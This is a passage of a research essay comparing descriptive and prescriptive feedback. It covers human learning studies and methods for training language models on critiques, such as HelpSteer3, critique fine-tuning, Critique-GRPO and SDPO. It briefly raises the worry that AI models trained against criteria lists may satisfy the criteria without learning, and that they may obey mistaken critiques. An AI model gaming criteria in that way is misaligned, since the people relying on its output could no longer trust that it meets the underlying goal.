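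Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, tested the idea for the US Army, which cares about how soldiers shoot when nobody is scoring them. In one experiment, 72 students had to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly one second. Over 140 attempts they saw graphs of their times, either after every attempt or after every 5, 10 or 15. During practice the average error was 22 milliseconds for students who saw a graph every time and 52 for those who waited for 15 attempts. Ten minutes later, without feedback, there was no reliable difference between the groups. Two days later the order had reversed. The students who had seen a graph every time were now off by about 51 milliseconds, and those who had waited for 15 attempts by about 26. (One sentence of the report attaches these last two figures to the wrong groups, but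 its discussion makes the direction clear.)

Schmidt and Shapiro suspected that people who have to wait for feedback use the time to judge their own errors. To test this, they had 78 students practise the same movement. Some saw the timer as soon as they finished, some waited eight seconds, and some had to guess their error during the wait. After two days without practice, the scatter in the students' times was 167 milliseconds for those who saw the timer at once, 142 for those who waited and 103 for those who guessed.

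Other results in the same report fit less well. Students who received feedback on a third of their attempts did not do significantly better two days later than those who received it on every attempt. In an earlier experiment, only men benefited from guessing their errors, and a follow-up with a faster movement did not convincingly reproduce the benefit. In the graph experiment, the groups differed in how far their average time was from one second but not in how consistent they were. Schmidt and Shapiro note elsewhere in the report that learners can usually correct an average bias in a trial or two.

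These experiments varied how often or how soon people learned an outcome. They did not compare description with prescription, although writers on feedback sometimes cite them as if they had. *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994) came closer to that comparison. Its participants practised moving to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results, which was either frequent or gradually withdrawn. Physical guidance is about as prescriptive as feedback can be, since it leaves the learner almost nothing to decide. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst retention of the four combinations, but on the transfer test both groups with frequent feedback were the least accurate.

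Later work has weakened the general claim considerably. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) cited several studies that did not find the reversal between practice and retention. In these studies, either less frequent feedback did not hurt practice or constant feedback did not hurt learning. For complex movements, more frequent feedback may even improve learning. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised for two days with feedback on all, half or none of their attempts. On the third day, without feedback, the group that had received it on every attempt did better than the group that had received none, and the group that had received it on half was in between.

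Older beginners at basketball seem to do best with an intermediate amount of feedback. In *Frequency of provision of knowledge of performance on skill acquisition*, Nunes, Souza and colleagues (2014) taught free throws to 60 people in their sixties. An instructor compared throws with a 14-item checklist and named the most important thing to correct. One group got this feedback after every throw, another after two throws in three, and the third after one in three. The two-in-three group did best at retention and at transfer (throwing from a new distance and angle). But it had also done best during practice, when the guidance hypothesis predicts that constant feedback works best. In a second experiment in his thesis, Nunes regrouped 40 older golfers by how much feedback they had received, and those with feedback on 55% of putts did better than those with feedback on 9%. He formed these groups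 after the fact, so other differences between the golfers could explain the gap.

The largest summary, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021), combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. It found that reducing the frequency of feedback had no significant effect during practice, soon after it or later, though most of the studies were far too small to detect one. A related analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, estimated the benefit of less feedback at 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The hypothesis predicts a larger benefit on delayed tests, but a difference of this size could easily be chance. A more recent golf experiment also found that reducing feedback had only a trivial effect on learning (*Autonomy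 support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*).

Textbooks still teach that people learn more when they get less feedback, but the evidence for this is now weak. The idea that people come to depend on instructions in particular is plausible but mostly untested. The best support for it here is a single experiment, the one on physical guidance.

### Verdicts, answers and explanations in school

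Education researchers have far more data, but they usually sort feedback by how much information it contains and rarely by whether it is descriptive or prescriptive. They commonly report effect sizes, which are differences between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. An effect size of 0.5 means the average student who got feedback did better than about 69% of those who did not.

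Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, combined 607 effects and found an average effect size of 0.41, but in more than a third of cases people did worse with feedback than without it. To explain this, they proposed that feedback helps less when it draws attention away from the task and towards the self, as both praise and discouragement can. Mason observes that sports coaching researchers have yet to take this variability seriously.

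Two later meta-analyses separate feedback by its content. *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) covered 40 studies. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) covered 435 studies of many kinds of teaching and found an average effect of 0.48.

| Feedback | Van der Kleij and colleagues | Wisniewski and colleagues |
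|---|---|---|
| Little information | 0.05 (right or wrong) | 0.24 (reward or punishment) |
| A correction | 0.32 (the correct answer) | 0.46 (corrective feedback) |
| Rich information | 0.49 (explanations and the like) | 0.99 (high-information feedback) |

The order is the same in both columns. In the computer-based studies, explanations had the largest advantage for higher-order learning, such as applying an idea to a new problem. Telling learners only whether they were right or wrong was nearly useless in those studies, which makes sense for a question with four options, where "wrong" rules out one and leaves three.

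The last two rows mostly compare a correction with a correction plus a reason, because an explanation usually comes with the correct answer. The correct answer is itself a prescription for a single question. The figures therefore support giving reasons, but they provide almost no evidence on whether to describe a fault or tell the student how to fix it.

Teachers of foreign languages have tested something closer to that choice, because a teacher can either mark an error or write in the correct form. Van Beuningen, De Jong and Kuiken (2012), in *Evidence on the Effectiveness of Comprehensive Error Correction in Second Language Writing*, compared the two methods with 268 secondary-school students in the Netherlands. Both made students' writing more accurate, including in new texts. Only written-in corrections had a lasting effect on grammar, while marking the error worked better for other errors,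 such as spelling. The pattern fits the explanation from motor learning. A student who has misspelled a word can often find the right spelling once she knows where to look, but underlining a verb doesn't teach her a grammatical rule she doesn't know.

### What makes writers revise

In *The Nature of Feedback*, Nelson and Schunn (2009) looked for the features of feedback that lead writers to act on it. They analyzed 1,073 pieces of feedback that students had written on each other's papers in an online peer-review system. They coded each piece for features such as praise, the location of the problem, a solution and an explanation. They also recorded whether the writer understood the comment, agreed with it and made the change.

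Of the possible links between a comment and a revision, only the writer's understanding of the comment was statistically significant; agreement with it was not. Writers understood a comment better when it summarized what they had written, located the problem or offered a solution. Summaries and locations are descriptive and solutions are prescriptive, so the helpful comments combined the two. For example, "Your second paragraph gives the improvement rates but not the dropouts. Add them there" has all three features.

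In Nelson and Schunn's data, explanations of the problem were associated with worse understanding, which seems to contradict the meta-analyses, where explanations do best. One possible reason is that teachers and software designers write better explanations than fellow students do. Another is that reviewers explain mainly when a problem is hard, so the confusion may come from the problem itself. The data are correlational, so they can't establish the cause. Nelson and Schunn also measured success by whether students revised the same paper. This measure favors solutions, because a student who pastes in a suggested sentence counts as a success even if she would make the same mistake in her next essay.

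### Following instructions after they stop paying

Psychologists have studied that danger in a much simpler setting. B. F. Skinner distinguished between behaviour that people learn from its consequences and behaviour that follows a rule someone has given them. The two can look identical as long as the rule is right. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing the consequences without announcing it and watching who adapts.

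Hayes, Brownstein, Haas and Greenway (1986), in *Instructions, Multiple Schedules, and Extinction*, did this with 55 college students who pressed a button for points. The game alternated between two conditions. In one, every 18th press earned a point, so pressing fast earned more points. In the other, a press earned a point only if at least six seconds had passed since the last one, so pressing slowly earned more. Some students received no advice about speed. Others received instructions to press fast, to press slowly, or to do each at the right time. After two 32-minute sessions, the students had a third in which no press earned points.

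In the first two sessions, students with full, accurate instructions sped up and slowed down exactly as the payoffs required, so they seemed to understand the game. But when the points stopped, they tended to carry on as before. The students who changed their behaviour were those who had to discover the right speeds for themselves. The instructed students had been responding to the instructions and not to the points, which was hidden while they performed well.

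Later experiments suggest that a history of success makes the problem worse. In *Persistent Rule-Following in the Face of Reversed Reinforcement Contingencies* (2017), Harte and colleagues gave some people a rule outright and had others derive part of it. After the payoffs reversed, those given the rule outright stuck to it more, but only if it had first worked for many trials.

There are good objections to the idea that rules make people insensitive. Pressing a button for no points takes only a little effort, so the students in the third session had no strong reason to stop. Galizio (1979), in *Contingency-Shaped and Rule-Governed Behavior*, gave people sometimes-false instructions while they worked to avoid losing money. They stopped following the instructions once obeying them cost them money. On this view, a bad rule persists because obeying it prevents the person from finding out that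 it is bad, as with the false warning about green blocks.

*Effects of Response Variability on the Sensitivity of Rule-Governed Behavior* (Joyce and Chase, 1990) argues that people fail to adapt because their responses have become routine. People who press at one steady speed have no way to notice that another speed would now earn more, whether the routine came from an instruction or from long practice. People did adapt when the experimenters encouraged them to vary their responses. An earlier study from the same group, by LeFrancois, Chase and Joyce (1988), found that people who had followed a variety of instructions coped better with a new reward schedule than people who had followed only one. These studies don't overturn the original finding, but they suggest that a rule's narrowness does more to prevent adaptation than the fact that somebody stated it.

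An alternative is to tell people how the payoffs work and let them choose what to do. Matthews, Catania and Shimoff (1985), in *Effects of Uninstructed Verbal Behavior on Nonverbal Responding*, compared the two kinds of statement by rewarding students for writing one or the other between rounds of a button game. Students who came to write what to do ("press fast") pressed accordingly. Students who came to write how the game awarded points did not reliably press at the speed that suited it, because knowing that points depend on the number of presses helps only if the student works out how fast to press. Descriptions have the same weakness for beginners at golf.

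These experiments tested instructions that people received before they acted, in games that most of them probably found boring. Students may also have kept obeying because they assumed the experimenter knew something they didn't, which would be fairly reasonable. The results are therefore suggestive at best about feedback on essays or tennis serves. But the experiments show a very useful way to test whether people are following a rule without understanding it, which is to change the situation so that following the rule no longer serves its purpose.

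### When students know exactly what earns marks

Education has a similar problem. Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as Learning?*, drew on a large study of colleges and workplace training in England, where teachers had made assessment criteria very explicit. They coached students towards the criteria, commented on drafts and told them what was still missing. More students passed, but Torrance worried that assessment had come to dominate the whole experience and that "criteria compliance" was replacing learning.

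Consider a medical student whose mark scheme includes "states the number of dropouts in each group". If her tutor writes "You need the dropout numbers for this mark", she will add them and get the mark. Nothing in the exchange requires her to know why the numbers matter, and neither she nor the tutor will find out whether she does. The opinion poll with its missing 92% would reveal it, but the poll is not on the mark scheme. (AI models that developers train against lists of criteria raise a similar worry.)

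Torrance's evidence that the practice was widespread is stronger than the evidence that students learned less than they would have with vaguer criteria. There is also a case for explicit criteria, because when a teacher's standards stay unwritten, the students who do best are often those who picked them up at home or at a better school. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Arguments Against the Use of Rubrics*, examined published objections to marking criteria and found that many had little empirical support. Researchers could settle the matter by testing both students who had seen explicit criteria and students who had not on work that the criteria do not cover.

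### Expertise, goals, complexity and the final test

The learner's prior knowledge is the best-supported of the conditions that decide which kind of feedback helps. Motor learning research lacks evidence on experts, but classroom research has plenty. *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity* (Tetzlaff et al., 2025) combined 60 experiments on how much assistance to give learners. More assistance improved results by about half a standard deviation for learners with little prior knowledge and lowered them by about 0.4 standard deviations for learners who knew more. Assistance included worked examples and other support as well as feedback, so the figures don't measure the effect of instructions alone. They do show that help suited to beginners can hold back more advanced learners.

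Knowing the goal is separate from having the skill to reach it. Sadler (1989), in *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems*, argued that students can improve only if they know what good work looks like, can compare their own work with it, and can do something to close the gap. Descriptive feedback helps with the comparison but assumes that students already know the goal and how to close the gap. Newell and Carlton (1987), in *Augmented Information and the Acquisition of Isometric Tasks*, asked people to press with a finger so that the force followed a set curve over time, and showed them a graph of each attempt. Adding the target curve to the graph helped only when the curve had an unfamiliar shape. People who already had the target in mind could correct themselves from a graph of what they had done. The review of 19 studies counts feedback that includes a target as prescriptive,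 so some of the advantage it reports for prescriptive feedback may come from knowing the goal.

How much searching a learner can manage depends on the complexity of the task. Wulf and Shea (2002), in *Principles Derived from the Study of Simple Skills Do Not Generalize to Complex Skill Learning*, argued that people practising an easy task benefit from conditions that make them think harder, such as less feedback. A difficult task already takes up their full attention, so they need the help. This could explain why withholding feedback worked for students timing a slide along a track but not for people learning a complex movement. It also suggests that a teacher could start with instructions and move towards descriptions as the task becomes easier for the learner.

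Finally, the choice between the two kinds of feedback depends on whether the writer will still have feedback when she needs it. If an editor will read every trial summary before publication, the writer can wait to be told "Add the dropout rate" and then add it, and only the editor's time is lost. The instruction is quicker than a description, and the summary comes out right. If the writer will one day work alone, she needs to retain what she learned, and the editor can check this by giving her a new trial to summarize without feedback.

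## Written critiques as training data

Developers who want models to learn from written critiques collect thousands of them in datasets. Each entry typically contains a prompt, a response, and a critique of that response, and many entries also include a revision. What a model can learn from an entry depends on what the critic wrote and which of these texts the model is trained to produce.

### One entry, taken apart

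Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, collected critiques of AI models' answers from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. One of the prompts is simply "Tourism marriage". A model replied with a definition, eight points about destination weddings and a list of ten popular places. One annotator's comment on this answer has these parts:

| Part | In this comment |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The answer is "mostly helpful" |
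| Description of the answer | It defines the term, explains key aspects and names popular destinations |
| Description of the fault | Some of the information is generic |
| Location | The bullet point about "unique experiences" |
| Explanation | Such information is "not necessary to write out" |
| Suggested fix | None |

The annotator never said what to change, but it was easy to infer. An editor deleted only the point about unique experiences from the answer.

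Another annotator also called the answer "mostly helpful" but listed only its strengths, so nobody could tell from that comment how to improve it. A third called it "perfectly helpful", and the researchers left that comment out of the training data for an editing model.

The entry also includes an edit the researchers labelled bad. Its editor removed the point about unique experiences too, but then cut a point about local economies and added advice on vendors' prices and legal paperwork. Some of these changes may be improvements, but no annotator had asked for them. The researchers found that such edits happened when editors disagreed with the comments. In the disagreements they inspected, the annotators were right much more often than the editors, who could save work by ignoring a serious fault.

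### What developers ask critics for

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) built an early OpenAI dataset with a narrower aim, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They wanted critiques that would help people notice flaws in summaries, so they asked labellers to point out a flaw. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom without saying that the kingdom is in a computer game. The critique is "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." This is an instruction, and the reader has to infer the fault. The revision adds the words "in the video game Minecraft".

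The same researchers wrote programs to criticize answers to simple puzzles. For addition, the program identifies a wrong digit and gives the right one. For a logic puzzle whose answer must meet a list of conditions, it identifies a condition the answer fails to meet. The study counts both as critiques, although the first is a correction and the second only describes the error.

Models now write many critiques themselves. For *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, with answers of mixed quality, and had it critique each answer.

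| Dataset | Critics | What the developers asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Paid labellers | A flaw in the answer |
| HelpSteer3 | Paid annotators, with specialists for science and code | A verdict on a five-step scale, then an explanation, in 2 to 10 sentences |
| Wang, Yue and Chen | GPT-4o | A detailed critique, including whether the answer is right |

These requests probably affect how much of each kind of feedback critics write. Critics who have to begin with a verdict will tend to justify it, often by describing what the answer does well, while those who have to find a flaw can go straight to the flaw or its remedy. Critics were not asked to separate description from prescription in any of the three datasets, so a developer who wants to compare the two has to sort the comments afterwards.

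### Three ways to train on the same entry

Suppose an entry contains the report of the back-pain trial, a summary, the comment "The summary leaves out the dropout rate" and a corrected summary. A developer can train a model to write the comment, to write the corrected summary given the comment, or to write the corrected summary from the report alone.

A model that learns to write critiques has to learn to find faults. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, labellers who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who didn't. But the model also picks up the critics' habits. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on their annotators' comments, many of its comments described an answer's quality without mentioning anything to improve. They typically passed three comments to an editing model, and only about two were useful to it. To get more useful comments, they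 generated more in total and favoured those with words such as "however" and "lack". Increasing the number of useful comments from 2 to 16 raised the revised answers' score from 87.0 to 89.0 on Arena Hard, where a judge model compares answers to difficult requests with those of an older model.

In the second approach, the model receives the comment along with the answer and learns to revise the answer. This should teach it to use comments, but copying is easier to learn because human editors keep most of an answer, so a model that repeats the original word for word gets most of the text right. After fine-tuning, the HelpSteer3 editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. The copying stopped after the researchers added reinforcement learning with a reward that favoured good edits over both unchanged answers and edits that departed from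 the comments.

That reward also teaches the model to obey, because it penalizes edits that ignore the comments even when the comments are mistaken. This was reasonable because the annotators were usually right, but a model trained this way sees few examples of an editor rightly rejecting a comment. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained with critiques in view may follow them indiscriminately. If a reviewer wrongly claimed that nobody had dropped out of the back-pain trial, such a model might delete the correct figures.

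Training a model with comments in its context can still improve the answers it writes without them. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, trained four small models on physics problems. GPT-4o compared each attempt with the correct solution and identified the first wrong step. If the model had misread the problem, the feedback was an instruction to reread it. If it had applied the wrong law, the feedback supplied the relevant principles and formulas, and if it had miscalculated, the feedback included the output of a program that did the calculation correctly. The model then revised its solution, and reinforcement learning rewarded revisions that got further before the first error.

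In tests without feedback, these models averaged between 54% and 64%, 10 to 20 points higher than the same models scored after fine-tuning on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning may account for part of the difference. Mistakes about which law applies were the hardest to remove. In the best case, the share of wrong answers containing them fell from 89.7% to 68.7%, while the share with calculation errors fell from 56.9% to 23.5%.

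The third approach leaves the comment out of the training text. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) had people comment on a model's first draft. A model then wrote revisions, and the researchers favoured those that a language model judged to have incorporated the comment. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to write the improved text directly from the source document.

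A descriptive comment, such as "The summary leaves out the dropout rate," and a prescriptive one, such as "Add the dropout rate," may lead to the same revision, in which case the model trains on identical text. Nothing in that text marks the dropout rate as the part that changed, so the model needs many such revisions to learn what they have in common. Revisions based on mistaken comments can also enter the training data, because checking whether a revision incorporates a comment does not show whether the comment was right.

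Training on revisions alone can still work well. Wang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that had been through comment, revision and selection, leaving the comments out of the training data, and its Arena Hard score rose from 85.0 to 88.4. A second model rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but the drafts behind its training data came from the first, much stronger model, so it was learning from that model as well as from the revisions.

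### Learning to criticize instead of imitate

Wang, Yue and Chen found that training a model to criticise answers can also make it better at answering questions. In their method, critique fine-tuning, the model reads a question and an answer and learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that answer. During testing it receives only a question and answers it directly.

They compared this with three kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model imitated the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had judged correct, or answers that GPT-4o had written itself. The figures are average percentages on six mathematics tests:

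| Model | Before training | Imitating the original answers | Best kind of imitation | Critique fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

All three models got worse when trained to imitate the original answers, but improved when trained to critique answers from the same collection. The first result is unsurprising because GPT-4o judged about 44% of the answers in the critique data to be wrong.

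The researchers checked several other explanations, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Critiques are usually longer than answers, but training on critiques about as long as ordinary answers still produced an average of 55.2%. Critiques of the model's own answers produced 55.1%, so the source of the faulty answers mattered little. Using the weaker GPT-4o-mini as critic had a larger effect, lowering the average to 52.0%, only slightly above the 50.4% from imitating GPT-4o's answers.

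These checks do not make critiques and correct answers equally informative. A critique of a wrong answer can explain where it fails and what the right step would have been, whereas a correct answer contains only the right steps. The advantage may therefore come from seeing an error next to its correction rather than from writing critiques. Researchers could test this by giving another model the same critiques to read and training it to write only the corrected answers.

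The gains carried over to some other tests. Critique fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 31.0% to 39.4% on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and from 39.3% to 47.5% on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. However, both comparisons are with the model before fine-tuning, and the training questions included some physics, chemistry and business. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, critique fine-tuning reached 6.49, against 5.41 for the best kind of imitation. The two scored almost the same on a test of following instructions.

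When the researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques, they found inaccuracies in about 20%, such as missed errors or correct steps marked as mistakes. Training on the critiques apparently worked despite these inaccuracies, but it did not make the models reliable at critiquing their own answers. When a model criticized and revised its own answers, it overlooked real errors, flagged correct solutions and did worse than when it answered directly.

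A later comparison was much less favourable. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used critique fine-tuning as a baseline for their method, training on about 4,000 questions instead of 50,000. Across eight tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% after critique fine-tuning and 33.0% after imitating expert solutions. The newer Qwen3-8B did better with imitation, averaging 56.3% compared with 54.2% after critique fine-tuning, which also lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 68.3% to 64.1%. Qwen3-8B already reasons at length before it answers, so learning to write another model's critiques may have disrupted a way of reasoning that worked better. The smaller dataset could also explain some of the difference. Critique fine-tuning seems to help some models a great deal, but it isn't a general replacement for imitation.

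### A verdict, an answer and a step-by-step critique

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a critique has to contain. They used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had finished reinforcement learning with scores alone. It still got about 29% of the training questions wrong in all four attempts. For these questions, they showed the model its failed solution with one of three critiques and asked it to try again. The first critique was only a verdict that the solution was incorrect. The second added the correct final answer, such as 7/25. The third, written by another model, went through the solution step by step and ended with a verdict.

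Their training method, Critique-GRPO, adds such revisions to reinforcement learning, so that even a question the model keeps failing can yield a correct attempt to reward. The model first writes several solutions to a question. If all of them fail, it revises them using critiques, and the method adds some of the revisions, preferably correct ones, to the original attempts. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely in response to the question without the critique, as in training on revisions only.

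| Critique | Failed questions repaired | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, scores only | – | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Bare verdict | 7.1% | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Verdict and correct answer | 6.9% | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step critique | 55.4% | 47.1 | 68.3 |

The last two columns are average percentages on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

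Surprisingly, the correct answer did not help with repairs. The model could have copied it out but evidently seldom did. A final answer gives the model the result it should reach but does not identify the faulty step, and knowing that step saved so much searching in Xu and colleagues' analysis.

The step-by-step critiques repaired about eight times as many questions as the bare verdicts, but the resulting models differed by only about two points. The model revises only when all its first attempts fail, so critiques play no part in much of the training. The gain also depends on how the training uses the revisions. Adding one randomly chosen revision per question raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 42.7% to only 43.3%, and choosing better revisions raised it to 44.0%. The rest of the gain, about three points, came from giving extra weight to the parts of the revisions to which the model had assigned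 low probability.

Only 60% of the step-by-step critiques were valid, so a fairly unreliable critic can still be useful when something else checks the revisions. In Critique-GRPO, a wrong critique mostly wastes an attempt, because a revision that reaches a wrong answer by following it earns no reward. Fine-tuning on every revision that follows its comment lacks this check, so it can train the model on wrong answers.

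In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques. It has much knowledge that a seven-billion-parameter model lacks, so the fuller critiques may have worked partly by passing on that knowledge. Another experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% after training with its own critiques, almost the same as with GPT-4o's. Its own critiques could not supply facts it lacked, but they gave it another chance to work through the problem.

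The comparison still can't show whether the repairs came from description or prescription. A step-by-step critique may identify an arithmetic error in step 7, which is a description, and then work out the correct value, which amounts to a correction. Zhang and colleagues separate these two cases in their theory but not in their experiment.

### Corrections, rules and vague advice

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) made a simpler comparison, between an informative correction and a request to try again. The models translated everyday requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for specifying how a system must behave over time. In one case, a user wanted a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the model wrote a formula that required it to be closed only at some point in that time. The user replied that the blind had to stay closed throughout,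 not just at one instant, and the model corrected the formula.

Four models were 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points more accurate when they received informative corrections than when they were told that the formula was wrong and to try again. The smallest model reached 44.0% with corrections and 17.5% with "try again", which was no better than its accuracy on a single attempt. The largest reached 99.5% with corrections and 89.9% with "try again".

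A model can also be unable to use a correction. A still smaller model, outside this comparison, improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%, although it received more than eight corrections per requirement. In another case, a user kept restating three missing conditions for a delivery robot, and the model produced the same incomplete formula from the fourth round to the tenth.

The result shows that the content of feedback matters, but the correction and "try again" differ in more than form. The correction specifies what the user wants, which the original requirement sometimes left unclear, while "try again" adds almost nothing. The correction about the blind also both prescribes a fix (stay closed throughout) and describes the fault (one instant is not enough). A fairer test of form would compare two messages that identify the same error, such as "The formula only requires the blind to be closed at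 one moment" and "Require the blind to be closed the whole time".

Critiques can also differ in breadth. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VERB-ICL*, had GPT-4.1 write notes on another model's errors with the correct answers in view. The notes then accompanied the examples in later prompts, without any training. The researchers sorted the notes by hand. A concrete rule might tell a model to leave the word "patients" out of the name of a disease, and a general guideline might tell it to check where each name begins and ends. Adding up their counts for three datasets of each type gives:

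| Task | Notes | Concrete rules | General guidelines | Misdiagnoses | Vague or too broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking names and other details in text | 457 | 6% | 88% | 4% | 2% |
| Translating requests into formal queries | 210 | 63% | 35% | not assessed | 2% |

Both useful categories are prescriptive, so the table compares narrower advice with broader advice. With 64 examples available, the notes improved results by about 1.1 points on average in the first type of task and 3.5 in the second, where concrete rules were more common. This is weak evidence for concrete rules, because the tasks and scoring methods also differ. Among the three query datasets, the one with the fewest concrete rules had the largest gain.

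Access to the correct answers had a clearer effect. When a model wrote the notes without seeing those answers, the benefit disappeared on both datasets Bai and colleagues used for this test. They also found that only a small fraction of the notes would have fixed the errors that prompted them, but using all the notes beat using only that fraction in 10 of 12 comparisons. A note that fails to fix one answer can still help with others, so developers who keep only the notes that lead to successful revisions may discard useful advice.

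## How a comment is turned into a change in the model

When a model is trained on revisions, a comment affects it only through the revised text. Ordinary reinforcement learning discards the comment's words, because it accepts only one number per attempt. In GRPO, a very common version for language models, the model writes several attempts at the same task, and the training program scores each one and subtracts the group's average from each score. Suppose four summaries of the back-pain trial score 4, 4, 6 and 6. The average is 5, so every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) in the first two summaries gets a weight of −1, and every token in the other two gets +1. Training then makes everything in the summaries that scored 4 less likely, including the correct figure of 45%. If all four summaries score 4, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

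*LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares how much information a score and a comment could carry. A score from 1 to 10 holds at most 3.3 bits, while a comment of 1,024 tokens could in principle hold about 17,600. The paper describes the comment figure as an upper limit, since ordinary language is redundant and a comment may contain little that helps.

### Self-distillation, step by step

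Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, get more out of the comment by using the same model twice, in a method called SDPO:

1. The model writes an attempt at a task.
2. A person or a program comments on it.
3. The model goes through its attempt again with the comment in its input. It writes nothing new. At each token, the training program records how probable the model now finds that token and the alternatives.
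4. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions without the comment move towards its predictions with the comment.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is:

L = Σ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ), summed over the tokens t of the attempt

Here x is the task, y₍<t₎ is the attempt before token t, and f is the comment. The first π gives the model's probabilities for the next token without the comment, and the second gives them with it. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities, p and q, differ by summing p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a)) over the possible tokens a. The training program holds the second set fixed because it could otherwise also reduce the KL by teaching the model to ignore comments.

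For one token, suppose the summary has reached "60% of the drug group improved, against 45% of the placebo group". The model ended the sentence there. A comma would have left room for "but 60 people on the drug and 20 on the placebo dropped out". The comment is "The summary leaves out the dropout rate." With invented probabilities, and ignoring all other tokens:

| Next token | Without the comment | With the comment | Log of the ratio |
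|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.10 |
| Comma | 0.10 | 0.70 | +1.95 |

The loss at this token is 0.90 × 1.10 − 0.10 × 1.95, or about 0.79. If one training step raises the comma's probability from 0.10 to 0.15, the loss falls to 0.65. The last column has the same role as the score in GRPO, but it differs from token to token. At "45" the comment changes almost nothing, so the correct figure stays about as likely as before.

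Hübotter and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n and then gave it the comment "Don't include n." The comment left most of the program's tokens about as probable as before and changed the probabilities of those that determine where the list ends.

Lowering the probability of the full stop doesn't teach the model what to write instead. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that if training scores only the token the model wrote, pushing that token down mostly raises the tokens the model already found likely. A good alternative with a tiny probability gains almost nothing. SDPO therefore compares the 100 most likely tokens at each position, which worked better than comparing only one.

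### What reaches the weights

Training updates the weights based on the difference the comment makes to the model's own predictions, so a description teaches only as much as the model can already infer from it. If a small model has never come across dropout rates, "The summary leaves out the dropout rate" may leave the probability of the full stop at 0.90. The probabilities with and without the comment are then equal, so the loss is zero and the weights don't change. "After the percentages, add that 60 people on the drug and 20 on the placebo dropped out" might still work, because the model can follow this instruction without knowing why dropout matters.

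For a capable model, the two comments may produce nearly the same shift and therefore nearly the same training. This follows from the loss, but Hübotter and colleagues did not test matched pairs of descriptions and instructions.

Their results with models of different sizes fit this account. SDPO beat GRPO clearly with the larger Qwen3 models and only slightly with the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO with an older 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smallest Qwen3 model did better when the researchers mixed the two methods, with most of the weight on the score.

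Training on repeated feedback can lead a model to solutions that a single comment cannot. Hübotter and colleagues picked 19 programming problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 50% chance of solving in 64 tries. When the model had seen one error message, its success rate was below 1% on nearly all of them and zero on 78%. They then used SDPO to train the model on one problem at a time, updating the weights after each batch of 16 attempts. On the nine hardest problems, it found a solution within 2,750 attempts 53% of the time, compared with 42% for repeatedly sampling from the unchanged model and 36% for keeping the error messages in a growing conversation. One problem was solved only by SDPO, after 321 attempts. Evidently, an error message that isn't enough to produce a correct program can still bring the next attempt closer to one.

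The loss does not check whether a comment is true. If the reviewer wrongly wrote that nobody had dropped out, and the model treated the comment as true, training would teach the error as efficiently as it teaches a correct point. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback can prevent learning. Methods that also reward correct revisions, such as Critique-GRPO, have some protection against this.

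### Error messages and worked solutions

The main test of SDPO used 131 competition programming problems from LiveCodeBench. After a failed attempt, the model received the kind of report programmers see, such as "division by zero" with the line number and the input that caused it. This feedback is purely descriptive because it doesn't say how to fix the code. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

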